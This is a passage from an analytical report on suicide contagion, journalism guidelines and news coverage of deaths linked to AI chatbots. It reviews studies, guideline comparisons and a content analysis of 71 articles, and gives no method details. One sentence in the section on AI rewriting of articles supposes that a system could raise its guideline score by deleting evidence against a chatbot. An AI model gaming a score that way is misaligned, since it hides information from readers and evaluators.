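**Method.** The evidence is fairly strong, though little of it comes from comparing articles. In Toronto, the odds of a rise in suicides were about 40% higher after articles with the method in the headline, but detailed descriptions of a method showed no clear effect, and neither did step-by-step accounts in Austria. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most adults already know the common methods and learn nothing new from an article about one, whereas readers of the East Asian newspapers did learn something new. Studies of celebrity deaths found an average rise of 30% in deaths by the reported method, which suggests that even a familiar method can become more salient when someone admired has used it. Technical information that a chatbot gave to a user would be among the most worrying details to publish if it was not already widely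 known.

Scotti Requena and colleagues say that detailed reporting of a suicide's location makes further suicides more likely, but the Austrian comparison found no such effect in 66 articles. Regional counts are a poor way to look for this effect, because if publicity drew a few more people a year to one public site, the numbers there could double without visibly changing the region's total. There is reasonable evidence for the effect at public sites already known for suicides, but almost none for private homes, where the main reason to leave out an address is the family's privacy.

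**Prominence and repetition.** In Austria, repetition was one of the few harmful features still linked to more suicides after adjustment for the others, with about 0.01 more suicides per 100,000 people for each additional report. In Toronto, suicides were slightly less likely to rise when newspapers had recently published more articles about suicide. But that count included every article on the subject, even those about prevention, so it is a weak test of repeated coverage of one death. Only 16 of the Austrian articles were on a front page, too few to show whether placement matters. Together with the dose-response findings for front-page and celebrity suicides, these results provide moderate evidence that heavy coverage of one death raises the risk, but very weak evidence that the position of a single article does.

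**Youth and likeness to the reader.** *Copycat effects after media reports on suicide* and the two reviews give moderate support for likeness as a risk, with the complication about method already described. Reports of young people's deaths are not necessarily the most dangerous. In the Austrian reports, a rise in similar suicides was more likely when the person who died had been between 30 and 64. In Toronto, articles about young people were followed by slightly fewer suicides than other articles. But most people who die by suicide are adults, and newspaper readers are older than average, so a count of all suicides mainly reflects effects on adults. For teenage readers, the link Gould found between prominent coverage and teenage suicide clusters should carry more weight than the Toronto total.

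Almost nothing is known about whether **romantic or sensational language** raises the risk. The Austrian researchers measured emotional language by counting words from a list of 183, such as "hatred" and "scream", and found no relation to suicides. They also counted words that express certainty, because black-and-white language may reinforce the narrowed thinking of someone in crisis. Suicides did rise after those words appeared, but the relation weakened once the researchers adjusted for other features and could then have been due to chance. Neither list would detect a tender account of a death as a release, which is what people usually mean by romanticising suicide. The Toronto coders looked for romanticised accounts directly and found only 47, with no sign of a rise in suicides after them.

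The odds of a rise in deaths were roughly twice as high after Toronto articles that described suicide as inevitable. This fits the normalisation theory and is one of the largest effects in the data, but only 44 of the 6,367 articles contained such a statement, so the true increase in the odds could be anywhere from 7% to more than threefold.

Neither dataset shows that **single-cause explanations** raise the risk. In both, suicides were if anything a little less likely to rise after an article that blamed one cause, and the Austrian result is based on 148 articles, more than for most features. A reader facing the same problem as the person who died might still conclude that suicide is what people in that position do, but nobody has shown this. For now, the better reason not to write that a chatbot caused a suicide is that the claim is probably inaccurate.

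### Stories of people who came through

In the Austrian study, suicides fell after only one of the four types of article. These articles, about 9% of the total, were mostly about people who had seriously considered suicide but gone on living. One quoted the singer Tom Jones, who had considered suicide before his first hit record. Suicides fell by an average of 0.08 per 100,000 people in the week after publication, compared with small or moderate rises after the other three types. The researchers suggested that readers also identify with the people in these stories, but take in survival as the outcome.

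This finding has all the weaknesses of the other Austrian results. A fall of 0.08 is about a quarter of the normal weekly rate, which is too large an effect to expect from short newspaper articles.

*Is the narrative the message?* found a similar pattern in Toronto. It classed 355 articles as protective because they included something like a message of hope or an alternative to suicide and mentioned no death or attempt. Over the four weeks after publication, suicides declined following these articles, rose or levelled off following the 2,882 potentially harmful ones, and hardly changed following the remaining 3,130. But Toronto averaged about 14 potentially harmful articles a week and fewer than two protective ones. Almost any four weeks that followed a protective article therefore also followed dozens of potentially harmful ones, and it is unclear how the analysis could have separated their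 effects. The earlier feature-by-feature analysis of the same articles found that no individual protective element was followed by fewer deaths.

American data give modest support. *Associations of suicide-related media reporting characteristics with help-seeking and suicide* (2023) examined 5,652 news reports from Oregon and Washington. Stories about recovery, prevention or suicidal thoughts were followed by more calls to the national crisis line over the next week than stories about a death were. Of these, only prevention stories were also followed by clearly fewer suicides than stories about a death.

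A rise in calls can also be a sign of distress. Calls also rose after stories about murder-suicides and clusters of suicides, and those stories may simply have upset people. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, which models how suicidal behaviour spreads, uses the weekly number of calls to estimate how many people are having suicidal thoughts.

#### The randomised trials

Randomised trials give better evidence of cause. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, obtained the individual results of 2,350 adults in eight such trials, six from Austria and two from Australia. In one trial, participants read a newspaper article about either a man who got through a crisis with help from a crisis line or residents annoyed by a local construction project. In another, men watched three hours of television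 about either men who had coped with suicidal thoughts or how the brain works.

The main analysis covered 569 people from six of the trials who counted as more vulnerable, usually because they had scored in the upper half of their group on a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Those who saw a recovery story scored 0.22 standard deviations lower afterwards than those who did not (95% interval 0.04 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a recovery story scored lower than about 59% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

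Among all participants, the difference was 0.06 and could easily have been due to chance. The stories also had no clear effect on willingness to seek help. The preregistered plan was to compare more and less vulnerable participants. The researchers later made the vulnerable group their main analysis, which is reasonable because prevention is meant for these people, but this was also the group in which the stories seemed to work.

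Only one of the six trials in the main analysis directly measured suicidal thoughts with a questionnaire. Four measured how far participants agreed with reasons for living or believed they could cope, and one used a test of unconscious associations. In three of the six, participants gave their final answers immediately after reading or watching, when a hopeful story was still fresh in their minds. No trial followed anyone for more than four weeks or was large enough to count suicide attempts or deaths. *Papageno effect of suicide prevention articles* (2021) adds that some earlier trials excluded people whose scores suggested clinically relevant suicidal thoughts, so the "vulnerable" participants were often not those in most danger.

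Later results are mixed. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) reports that influencers' posts about hope and recovery reduced suicidal thoughts, especially in people who had more of them to begin with, and made people more willing to seek help. *The STORY MINE Digital Recovery Narrative Intervention for Personal Recovery* (2026), a small pilot trial, gave psychiatric patients general stories of recovery from mental illness. Their hope and confidence fell slightly relative to the comparison group, but most of the differences nearly disappeared without two participants who had a crisis during the trial. The stories were not specifically about suicide, and the trial was too small to show harm, but the result is a reason not to assume that inspiring stories suit everyone.

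#### Logic's song about a crisis line

The strongest evidence that a recovery story can affect the number of suicides comes from a hip-hop song that the American rapper Logic released in April 2017 and named after the phone number of the national crisis line. In the song, a suicidal caller reaches someone who listens, and by the end he wants to live. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues published an interrupted time series in 2021 that compared calls and suicides with forecasts for the 34 days when the song was getting the most attention, after its release and two televised performances. The crisis line received 9,915 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5%), with a 95% interval from 36 to 453 fewer.

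Calls rose while deaths fell, so the additional callers were probably looking for help and not just reacting to something distressing. The size of the fall in deaths is less certain. One fewer death per 40 additional calls would be a remarkable success rate for any crisis service, so either the song also helped people who never called or the true reduction is near the low end of the interval. The researchers also chose the 34 days by how much people were discussing the song online. This is a sensible way to measure attention, but different days might have given a different total.

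### Does it help to add a helpline number?

Unlike Logic's song, most news stories about a suicide describe a death and then print a helpline number at the end. No study has shown that adding the number to such a story protects anyone.

In Austria, suicides rose slightly after the 28 articles that gave details of a support service. The details themselves are unlikely to have caused the rise, since these articles also tended to contain expert warnings that social problems were getting worse, and after adjustment for other features the rise could have been chance. In Toronto, suicides were somewhat less likely to rise after the 123 articles with information about local services, but that could also have been chance. *Is the narrative the message?* could not examine crisis information in stories about a death because there were too few such stories.

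In an experiment reported in *Media reporting on suicide*, Williams and Witte randomly assigned people to read one of three articles. They tested whether a suicide story did any harm and whether adding information about suicide and sources of help would reduce it. With a few minor exceptions, the story had no effect on readers, with or without the additions. The helpline details therefore had no measurable harm to prevent, so the experiment provides little evidence about readers who are already in danger.

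There is still a good case for printing a crisis line's number. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of services that people can use without an appointment or referral, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, and in all of them callers were less distressed after the call. Some would have improved anyway, because people often call when they feel at their worst, but a reader who wants to talk to someone should not have to search for the number. Including it does not make a detailed account of the method safe to print.

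## What do the reporting guidelines ask, and do they work?

Suicide reporting guidelines ask journalists to leave out the method, the place and the contents of any note, to avoid heavy coverage and oversimplified explanations, and to tell readers where to find help. Newspapers tend to describe methods less often after a country introduces guidelines. Nobody knows whether fewer people die as a result, and researchers have examined this in only three studies.

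### The 14 international recommendations

Most national guidelines resemble the World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023). The organisation first published it in 2000 and wrote the current fourth edition with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. This edition lists six things journalists should do and eight they should not.

Some recommendations are meant to keep practical information away from readers in crisis. Journalists should not describe the method, name or describe the site, or use photographs, recordings or links that show the scene. If an editor decides a report has to mention the method, it should do so once, in general terms, somewhere in the middle.

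Other recommendations limit the attention a death receives. Newspapers should carry the story on an inside page, broadcasters should not lead with it, and neither should repeat it without good reason. Headlines should avoid sensational language and should not use the word "suicide" except in stories about prevention. Journalists should take particular care with celebrity deaths. The World Health Organization also advises against live blogs of a high-profile death and against unmoderated reader comments.

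The advice on language and explanation is meant to make the death less appealing and harder to identify with. Under the guidelines, journalists should not romanticise a suicide, present it as a normal reaction to trouble, reduce it to one cause, or report the details of a note. The rule on notes also covers final text messages, emails and social media posts, even if they are already public, because a news story brings them to a different audience.

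Journalists should also say where to get help, preferably at the start of the story. They should mention only a few services, since a long list can leave readers unsure which to call. They should give accurate facts about suicide but avoid "myths versus facts" articles, because readers tend to remember the myths. They should also tell stories of people who have coped with suicidal thoughts.

The remaining two recommendations protect reporters, who may find the work distressing, and bereaved relatives, who may be at risk themselves and whose grief may distort their memories. Relatives should see their own account before publication if possible. In the chatbot cases, the parents are often both the main source and the plaintiffs, so a reporter has to protect them while also checking their claims.

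### Where guidelines disagree

The table compares this advice with Samaritans' 2026 guidelines for the United Kingdom and Ireland and the US recommendations on the website Reporting on Suicide.

| Subject | International | UK and Ireland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | No description; at most one general mention | No mention | No description |
| Place | No name or details | No details if the place is public | Keep it general |
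| Note or last messages | No publication, even if already public | Avoid the contents | Say a note exists, but not what it said |
| "Suicide" in the headline | Only in stories about prevention | No rule against it | Used in the model headline |
| Cause | Never a single factor | No speculation about a "trigger" | No single cause; describe risk factors |
| Portrait of the person | Family's permission needed unless widely known; not prominent | Neutral, not large or repeated | No specific advice |
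| Placement | Not the top story | Not the front page or lead item | No specific advice |

Samaritans' guidelines are stricter than the World Health Organization's (WHO) about reporting the suicide method, but more lenient about reporting the location. In a separate recommendation on young people's deaths, Samaritans asks journalists not to give these deaths undue prominence, repeat photographs or use emotive language. The WHO guidelines describe young people as vulnerable but have no separate recommendation about them.

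The US recommendations are the strictest about personal details. They suggest writing that someone had many friends rather than that he was class president and captain of the swim team, because readers may over-identify with a person described so vividly. A family that wants the public to know who their child was may find this hard to accept.

The advice on causes is the least consistent. The US recommendations warn against oversimplifying, but in one of their model sentences, a man who died because he lost his job becomes a man who died after years of depression, which arguably repeats the mistake with a different cause. The World Health Organization notes that many suicidal people have no mental health condition. The Radio Television Digital News Association, a US body for broadcast and online journalists, goes further. Its guidance, revised in November 2025, advises against any theory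 or information that suggests a reason. Taken literally, that would stop a station from reporting a wrongful-death suit, because such a suit consists of a theory about why someone died. The international wording is more workable because it leaves room for one factor to have mattered a good deal, while advising against presenting it as the whole explanation.

Reporting guidelines disagree even about vocabulary. Samaritans and the World Health Organization both accept "took their own life" as an alternative to "committed suicide", but former editors of Stanford University's student newspaper call "took their own life" a euphemism and tell reporters to avoid it (Bagdasarian, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Responsibly on Campus Suicide (RROCS)*). Guidance for campaigners and officials also varies. *Systematic comparison of recommendations for safe messaging about suicide in public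 communications* examined 24 sets of guidelines and found no recommendation common to all of them, though there was more agreement about what not to say than about what to say.

### Nothing about chatbots

None of the three sets of guidelines in the table mentions chatbots or chat logs. The omission is unsurprising in the 2023 international edition, but Samaritans published its guidelines as recently as June 2026. The broadcasters' guidance does not mention them either, although the association revised it three months after the Raines sued OpenAI.

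In its *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, Samaritans expresses serious concerns about chatbots' safety and asks the British government to bring all of them within the Online Safety Act, the UK's law on harmful online content. But the briefing is about the danger to users, and reporters writing about the resulting deaths need different advice. Some training exists, such as the Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI chatbots and mental health*, a one-hour event in September 2025 on how to report on the risk responsibly.

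For now, journalists have to apply existing guidelines by analogy. The international rule on final messages plausibly covers the last thing a person typed to a chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers months of earlier conversation or the chatbot's replies, which the person who died did not write. Samaritans, in a separate guide on online suicide content, advises journalists not to point vulnerable people towards harmful sites and forums. That advice makes sense for an obscure forum, but a reporter can hardly hide the existence of a product that hundreds of millions of people already use.

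### Who can enforce the guidelines?

Most guidelines are advisory, and Samaritans says its own are not meant to limit press freedom. Some countries' press and broadcasting codes do contain rules about suicide, mostly on the method. In Britain, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces a code for many newspapers. Under the code, newspapers should avoid excessive detail about the method, but they keep the right to report legal proceedings. What counts as "excessive" is open to interpretation, and IPSO has also asked journalists whether details of a location could count as part of a method, according to the journalism-ethics site iMediaEthics.

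Most of the chatbot lawsuits are in the United States, which has no comparable regulator for newspapers. American editors covering those lawsuits follow the guidelines only if they choose to.

New Zealand has gone much further and made it illegal to publish some details. Its law has restricted reports of self-inflicted deaths since 1951, and until 2016 it prohibited almost all details. For deaths since 22 July 2016, people may report a suspected suicide before the coroner has ruled, according to the Ministry of Justice. But it is still an offence to publish the method, or any detail that suggests it, such as the place, without the coroner's permission. The law applies to everyone, including private individuals posting on social media.

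In the law thesis *You Can't Print That! Suicide Reporting and the Law*, Beck (2026) calls New Zealand's position unique among common-law countries, although coroners in New South Wales can forbid publication in particular cases. Beck concludes that the risk of imitation justifies restrictions, but that the current ones limit free expression more than necessary and are so unclear that they criminalise people needlessly. Beck also examines whether the law keeps coroners' findings from the public. This matters because coroners recommend ways to prevent similar deaths, and their recommendations can be hard to explain without saying how someone died.

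Beck found no study of how New Zealand's media have reported suicide since the 2016 change, so we cannot say whether the threat of a fine works better than advice.

### How researchers score an article

Researchers usually measure whether journalists follow guidelines by turning each recommendation into a yes-or-no question and having people answer the questions for each article in a set. Standard tools make the results easier to compare. PRINTQUAL, which British researchers published in 2014, is a scale for scoring the quality of newspaper reports. TEMPOS (Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayal of Suicide), from Stanford, is a rating scale that journalists can also use to check their articles before they publish.

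Marking articles by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. In *Applying language models for suicide prevention* (2025), Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues had two psychology students and two models, GPT-4 and Claude Opus, mark 40 Israeli newspaper articles against a checklist based on the international guidelines. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if their scores are unrelated. The students' agreement with each other was 0.92. GPT-4's agreement with the two students was 0.81 and 0.87, and Claude's was 0.73 and 0.78. The two models agreed less with each other, at 0.68. Both models are now long out of date, and current ones may well do better.

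These figures compare total scores, and two raters can give an article the same total while finding different faults in it. It is also unclear whether a higher score means better or worse reporting. Elyoseph and colleagues treat both Claude's lower totals and GPT-4's higher marks on the questions about causes as harsher verdicts on the articles. One item on their checklist is whether an article suggests a link between suicide and the person's mental state, so an article could lose a mark for following the US recommendations' model sentence about depression.

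In *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage*, Levi-Belz and Elyoseph (2026) had an AI system rewrite 120 articles in English, Hebrew and French. Adherence to the guidelines rose from about 45% to about 85%, and a new group of human raters confirmed the improvement. But the scores don't measure whether the rewritten articles kept as much information as the originals, so a system that rewrites for a higher score could raise it by deleting evidence against a chatbot.

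### Did newspapers change what they print?

Guidelines usually changed some aspects of reporting. Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 11 countries and territories, published between 2003 and 2025. Fourteen measured reporting and three measured suicides, including two that measured both. For each recommendation, they compared the share of articles that followed it before and after the guidelines came out. The risk ratio is the later share divided by the earlier one. For example, if 60% of a newspaper's articles left out the suicide method before the guidelines, a ratio of 1.33 means that about 80% did afterward.

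| Recommendation | Studies | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 | 0.92 to 13.10 |
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 | 1.30 to 1.88 |
| Report stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 | 0.83 to 5.03 |
| Take particular care with celebrity suicides | 5 | 1.79 | 0.82 to 3.91 |
| Take care when interviewing the bereaved | 5 | 1.03 | 1.00 to 1.06 |
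| Avoid prominence and repetition | 6 | 0.98 | 0.78 to 1.12 |
| Leave out the method | 12 | 1.33 | 1.15 to 1.53 |
| Leave out the place | 7 | 1.12 | 0.90 to 1.38 |
| Avoid sensational, romantic or normalising language | 11 | 1.12 | 0.98 to 1.29 |
| Avoid single-cause explanations | 10 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.33 |
| Avoid sensational headlines | 12 | 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.13 |
| Avoid photographs, recordings and links | 11 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.04 |
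| Leave out the details of a note | 6 | 0.96 | 0.93 to 1.00 |

No study measured the recommendation about journalists' own wellbeing. The interval for prominence does not fit its estimate, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

Studies show a clear improvement on only three recommendations: giving accurate facts, leaving out the method and avoiding single causes. The result for the method matters most because reporting the method has the strongest evidence of danger. That result also held both in studies of coverage soon after the guidelines appeared and in studies of coverage months or years later. The result for single causes is less certain because smaller studies found bigger improvements, a possible sign of publication bias.

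There was no clear change on the place of death, and reporting of notes may have become slightly worse. This may be partly because there was little room to improve. In the Austrian sample from 2005, only 24 of 497 articles quoted a note, so 95% already followed that recommendation and full compliance would have given a ratio of only 1.05. Only 28 of the same articles gave details of a support service, and a newspaper starting from that level can triple its rate by adding a phone number to a few more stories.

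All 14 studies of reporting only compared one period with another. For example, a South Korean study compared 2004 with 2013, and an American one compared 1990 with 1995. Newspapers changed in many ways over those years, and some might have dropped details of suicide methods without any guidelines. None of the studies used PRINTQUAL or a similar standard tool, so studies from different countries could also differ in what they counted as describing a method.

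Some of the evaluators also helped write the guidelines. The World Health Organization credits Thomas Niederkrotenthaler as a leader of its 2023 edition and Jane Pirkis as leader of the 2008 one. Both are among the meta-analysis's seven authors. This overlap is normal in a small field, and they report the disappointing results along with the good ones. A sceptical editor might still want an evaluation by outsiders.

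### Did fewer people die?

The three studies of deaths, one from Austria and two from Canada, give a pooled rate ratio of 0.97, meaning suicide rates were 3% lower after the guidelines. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 1.11, so the true change could be anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The results also varied between the studies far more than chance would explain.

The original studies adjusted for long-term trends, but the pooled figure apparently compares unadjusted average suicide rates before and after the guidelines. In Austria, those averages cover 17 years before the guidelines and 18 years after. In one of the Canadian studies, the period after the guidelines is 2019 to 2021, mostly during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many things other than newspaper coverage affected suicide rates in those years.

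Such a comparison could not detect an effect of realistic size anyway. Suppose that coverage of a famous person's suicide raises suicides by 10% for a month, and that a country has one such death a year. Even if perfect reporting prevented the entire rise, the annual total would fall by less than 1% (10% ÷ 12). In the United States that would save about 400 lives a year, a large benefit for advice that costs almost nothing. But a study with a margin of error of more than 10% either way could not detect a change that small.

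The inconclusive result is therefore not evidence that the guidelines fail. It doesn't support Scotti Requena and colleagues' conclusion that the guidelines cause no harm either, because the interval includes a rise. A better reason to expect no harm is that it's hard to see how leaving the method out of a news story would lead anyone to suicide.

#### Austria after 1987

Supporters of guidelines most often cite the 1987 campaign in Vienna. The World Health Organization credits it with a 75% fall in suicides by the method that newspapers had been dramatising, and a 20% fall in the city's overall suicide rate. The first fall cannot fully explain the second, because that method would have had to account for about 27% of all suicides in the city (0.20 ÷ 0.75), and its real share was far smaller. Either better reporting also reduced suicides by other methods, or the overall rate was falling for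 other reasons.

Suicide researchers later distributed the guidelines to newspapers across the country. Niederkrotenthaler and Gernot Sonneck studied the national figures in 2007 and found that suicides had fallen, most clearly in regions where newspapers worked closely with the guidelines' developers. This was the largest reduction among the three results in the meta-analysis.

The regional difference is better evidence than the national fall because a nationwide change, such as better treatment for depression, should have helped every region. But nobody randomly assigned newspapers to cooperate, so regions with cooperative newspapers may also have had more active prevention services.

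Canada did not repeat Austria's success. Some Canadian journalists opposed the guidelines, and the results were better in Ontario than in the country as a whole. In Australia, where journalists helped write the guidelines and project staff briefed newsrooms in person, reporting improved on points where other countries made little progress, such as celebrity suicides. Scotti Requena and colleagues suspect that this kind of cooperation explains the difference. They planned to test this but couldn't, because many studies did not record how the guidelines were promoted.

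### Why some journalists object

One objection is that editors, not health experts, should decide what the public can read. This is a strong objection to New Zealand's law, as Beck's conclusion suggests, but a much weaker one to advice that editors can ignore. The World Health Organization describes prevention as a balance between the public's "right to know" and the risk of causing harm.

Journalists can also fairly say that the evidence is weak. Most of the individual recommendations have little direct support, and nobody has shown that the guidelines as a whole reduce deaths. But some recommendations withhold less important information than others, so they need less evidence to justify them. Readers rarely need to know the method, so even moderate evidence of danger is enough to justify leaving it out. Leaving out every suggested reason for a death, as the American broadcasters' guidance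 advises, could conceal a serious failure by a company or a hospital, so justifying it would take much stronger evidence than anyone has.

Others worry that caution turns into silence, which could add to the stigma around suicide. The Radio Television Digital News Association partly shares this concern. It notes that many newsrooms don't report the suicides of people who were not well known, but says less coverage is not automatically safer, because a community may then fail to recognise a problem or find the resources to deal with it. Defenders of the guidelines usually reply that they ask for careful reporting, not silence, and encourage stories about prevention and recovery. This is mostly true, though the World Health Organization also advises against flooding a community with stories about suicide, even helpful ones.

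Four Stanford students died by suicide while Bagdasarian and colleagues were running the student newspaper. They write that covering suicide goes against a journalist's training to publish every detail as fast as possible. With advice from the university's mental health experts, they produced a special issue that told stories of survival and exposed the shortcomings of the university's services. A reporter can show that a counselling service is inadequate without describing anyone's death. This is harder in the chatbot cases, where the alleged failure is often in the chat log itself.

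## Does news coverage of chatbot-linked deaths follow the guidelines?

News coverage of chatbot-linked deaths often doesn't follow the guidelines, at least on the points that researchers have checked. In the only systematic count so far, three-quarters of news stories about people who came to harm after using chatbots gave no crisis line or other source of help, and about half had alarmist headlines. Nobody appears to have counted how often these stories give the place of death or the suicide method, which is the riskiest of these details.

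### The 71 articles

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. They searched Google News for chatbots together with words such as "suicide", "psychosis" and "delusion", and looked at the first 100 results of each search. They kept articles in English or French in which a news outlet described a specific person whose mental health had deteriorated after they used a chatbot. Two people coded each article and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not check the articles against court or medical records, because they were studying the coverage rather than the cases.

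Only 18 of the 71 articles included a helpline or other crisis resource. The coders classed 29 headlines as alarmist, meaning they emphasised danger, catastrophe or an imminent threat, and another eight as moral panic. Chung and colleagues don't report how often the two coders agreed before discussing their ratings. Their initial agreement matters because a headline that accurately reports a serious allegation can easily sound alarming.

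The coders left some entries blank, so several other counts are out of about 60. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of 61 articles, relatives' accounts in eight, lawsuits in seven, and police or medical documents in one. These categories overlap because lawsuits often quote the logs. The most common causal wording was "alleged", in 33 of 61 articles, followed by "contributed to" in 14 and "caused" in five. Calls for regulation appeared in 51 of 60 articles.

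A percentage can be misleading when it leaves out articles with blank entries. The review reports that 93% of articles mentioned a lawsuit, which is 42 out of 45. The coders recorded nothing about legal action for the other 26 articles, presumably in many cases because there was none. The 42 articles make up 59% of all 71.

### Articles are not cases

According to the review's abstract, 35 of 61 "cases" ended in suicide, but there were only 36 cases, so the 61 must be articles. One of the review's most striking results, that the outcome was fatal for 19 of 21 minors but only 17 of 35 adults, also counts articles, so a teenager who appeared in several articles is counted several times. The result is good evidence that reporters wrote about teenagers mainly when they had died, but it doesn't show whether chatbots harm teenagers more than adults.

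In an article republished by Stuff (2026), Hudon wrote that media reports concentrate heavily on severe outcomes, particularly suicide and hospitalisation. Some of that concentration comes from the search, which included only articles that described a psychiatric crisis or deterioration.

The articles' dates are a bigger problem. The search allowed anything published since November 2022, but all 71 articles appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, possibly because Google News tends to favour recent stories. The sample therefore has none of the original coverage of the Belgian death in March 2023 or of Megan Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024. It also misses the first three weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, when reporters had the most new detail from the complaint to print.

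Only 36 of the 61 articles with a coded outcome described a suicide. Most of the others described a stay in a psychiatric hospital or some other harm. Chung and colleagues don't say which articles gave a crisis line. If all 18 that gave one were among the 36 about suicides, half of the suicide stories would have included one, rather than a quarter.

The paper's coders recorded many details, including the chatbot's persona, the length of the conversations and the company's response, but not the method, the place of death, photographs or the contents of a note. The review bears directly on about three of the World Health Organization's 14 recommendations: saying where to find help, avoiding sensational headlines and avoiding single-cause explanations. The team published its dataset as a spreadsheet and saved every article as a PDF, so someone could fill the gap in a few days by rereading all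 71 with a standard tool such as TEMPOS. No later study seems to have done this, or to have recorded the method and place of death in another sample.

### How often do stories blame only the chatbot?

Few reporters say outright that "Chatbot X caused Person Y to die", the simplistic narrative that Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* objects to. Only five of the 61 coded articles (8%) used the word "caused", but 57 (93%) acknowledged no alternative explanation.

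The true rate of single-cause explanations is somewhere between 8% and 93%. The 8% figure is hard to believe, since the coders judged that 45 of the 61 articles attributed the harm mainly to the chatbot's behaviour and another eight mainly to the company or its design choices. An article can use "alleged" in every paragraph and still leave readers with only one account of why someone died. The 93% figure may be too high, because an article could mention other troubles without the coders crediting it with an alternative explanation. They credited only four articles with one, but sixteen reported or implied a history of mental illness and many referred to other stresses in the person's life.

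Articles that relied mainly on chat logs were less likely to use the word "caused". One of the 34 did, compared with four of the other 27. These numbers are small, but more careful wording makes sense if most of the logs reached reporters through lawsuits. Court reporters habitually write "alleged", which also protects newspapers from libel claims. It is less clear whether the word helps readers in crisis, who may absorb the story but overlook the qualifier.

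The timing of the lawsuits makes one-sided explanations more likely. A reporter who writes about a complaint on the day it is filed has the family's full account and often a short statement from the company. Among 60 articles with a coded company response, 27 reported new safety measures, 17 said the company had not commented, and only four reported a denial. OpenAI gave its account of Adam Raine's earlier risk factors about three months after his parents sued. Reporters who add such an account should attribute it as carefully as they attribute the family's claims.

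The reviewers say repeatedly that news reports cannot establish cause, yet they conclude that chatbots "can become catalysts for psychiatric decompensation" in people at high risk. That may be true, but they can't establish it by counting newspaper articles.

### Is it worse than other coverage of suicide?

Most reporting on suicide breaks some guidelines, so these numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. The largest recent one is a Canadian study, *Good News?* (Whitley and Careau, 2025), which assessed 3,232 articles published by 47 news sources between April 2019 and March 2023. Over the four years, journalists became more likely to say where to find help and to quote experts, and less likely to give a single cause, use sensational language or describe a method in detail. Even in the final year, fewer than a third of the articles included information about help. *Assessing Adherence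 to Responsible Reporting of Suicide Guidelines* (Antebi, Carmichael and Whitley) gives full percentages for 1,330 articles, apparently from the first year of the same project.

The closest precedent for the chatbot stories is probably coverage of the "Blue Whale Challenge", an online game that supposedly pushed young people towards self-harm and suicide. As with chatbots, reporters in several countries linked a new technology to the deaths of teenagers. *Evaluating News Media Reports On the 'Blue Whale Challenge'* (Roth, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) analysed a random sample of 150 articles from 2017 and 2018, of which 120 came from Indian sources.

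| Feature of the article | Chatbot stories (71) | Canadian suicide stories, 2019–20 (1,330) | Blue Whale stories (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says where to find help | 25% | 17% | 2% (a specific service) |
| Quotes an expert | 68% (any kind) | 18% (on suicide) | 14% (doctor or mental health professional) |
| Sensational wording | 52% (headline) | 16% (anywhere) | 31% (headline) |
| Gives or implies one cause | 8% to 93% | 9% | 81% |
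| Gives the method | Not counted | 39% | 32% |
| Gives the place | Not counted | 40% | Not counted |
| Quotes a note | Not counted | Not counted | 7% |

The chatbot stories seem no less likely than other suicide coverage to include crisis resources. 25% of them did, compared with 17% of the Canadian articles and 11% of the 63 American articles about Robin Williams's death that Carmichael and Whitley studied. The difference could be due to chance, because even if the 71 chatbot articles were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 37%. It could also reflect when the articles were published, since Canadian reporting improved after 2020 and American reporters have had a three-digit crisis number, which takes almost no space to print, since 2022.

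Headlines may be worse, but the studies measured different things. For the Canadian figure, coders checked the whole article for specific phrases that the guidelines discourage, whereas Chung and colleagues judged the tone of the headline. A story about a company that allegedly harmed a child will usually have a more alarming tone than a story about a local death, even if both reporters follow the guidelines.

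It is not possible to say whether single-cause explanations are more common than usual, partly because estimates of the usual rate differ widely. Whitley and Antebi (2023), in *Canadian news media coverage of suicide during the COVID-19 pandemic*, again put them below 10%. But *Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting* found "simplistic reasons" for suicide in 28% of 150 articles from Canadian broadsheets and 63% of 150 from Israeli tabloids. Different definitions explain some of the gap between the two Canadian figures, but the judgement is also hard to make. When Antebi and her co-author first tried it separately on 20 articles, their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though it improved after more training.

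#### A guess about the method

Ordinary suicide coverage gives a rough idea of how often chatbot stories are likely to mention the method. The Canadian average of 39% includes articles about research and policy, which seldom mention a method. Just over half of articles about a suicide death did, as did 69% of those about murder-suicides. Antebi and colleagues point out that murder-suicides often lead to trials and inquests, and that journalists can feel obliged to report official material word for word. Chatbot lawsuits also produce official documents, so half or more of chatbot stories may mention the method, but this is a guess because no one has counted.

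Coverage of Robin Williams's death is a useful comparison because most of the chatbot articles were American. Carmichael and Whitley found that 46% of the American articles they studied about his death described his suicide method.

### What the Blue Whale stories got wrong

Roth and colleagues' best-known result is that 81% of the articles broke at least one of 12 guidelines meant to prevent contagion. This is weak evidence that stories about dangerous technology are unusually bad. One of the guidelines forbids the word "commit" for suicide, which 58% of the articles used, so at most 23% broke only other guidelines. At least half of the ordinary Canadian articles would fail a similar test, because half had "suicide" or a synonym in the headline.

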